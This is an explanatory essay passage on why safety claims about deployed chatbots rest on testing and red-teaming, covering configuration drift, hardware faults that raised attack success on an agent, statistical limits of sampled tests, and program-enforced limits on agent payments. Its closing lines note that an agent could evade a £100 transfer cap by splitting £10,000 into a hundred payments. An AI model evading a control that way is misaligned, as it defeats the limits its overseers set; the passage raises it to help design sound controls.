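Nobody has a formal specification of what counts as a harmful answer from a chatbot, and the network is far too large for today's verifiers. Safety claims about leading models therefore rest mainly on tests and on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues described this as current practice in 2024.

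Strictly speaking, a test applies only to the configuration that answered the test prompts. That configuration includes the model's parameters, the number format, the kernels, the batch sizes, and any hidden instructions or filters. Two services can offer a model with the same name and parameters but differ in all the rest. For example, the compiler bug in Anthropic's own service did not affect the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google offer. Tests before release also cannot detect a fault that an engineer introduces months later, so some tests have to run continuously on the live service.

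Small numerical differences probably have little effect on the average result of a safety test. They change individual answers, but there is no obvious reason for them to make most answers more harmful. However, in experiments by Rubey and colleagues, one selected fault in the parameters raised the success rate of attacks on an agent from 31% to 43%, although random faults hardly changed it. A faulty copy of a model could therefore behave worse than the copy that passed the test, and an operator using thousands of chips has to expect some faulty ones.

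Reproducible kernels would make it easier to apply test results to a live service. If the live service returns the same bits as the tested one, every recorded answer also applies to it. Vosti's proof guarantees this only while the GPU and the compiler stay the same. Comparing the two services on a sample of prompts would be weaker evidence, though it would reveal many configuration errors.

Even bit-identical execution doesn't show how a model will behave on prompts that nobody tried. If a model gives no harmful answer to 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that receives 100 million similar requests a day would give 300,000 harmful answers. Attackers make this estimate less reliable, because they search for prompts that a random sample would almost never contain.

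A stronger guarantee is possible if the model acts through a program that people can specify. Suppose an agent can make payments, but a separate program rejects every transfer above £100. This limit holds whichever tokens the model produces, so rounding, batch sizes and faulty GPUs in the model's data centre cannot break it. The payment program still needs protection against compiler bugs and hardware faults, but it is small enough for the methods that worked for seL4. The specification also needs care, because an agent could still send £10,000 in a hundred transfers of £100.
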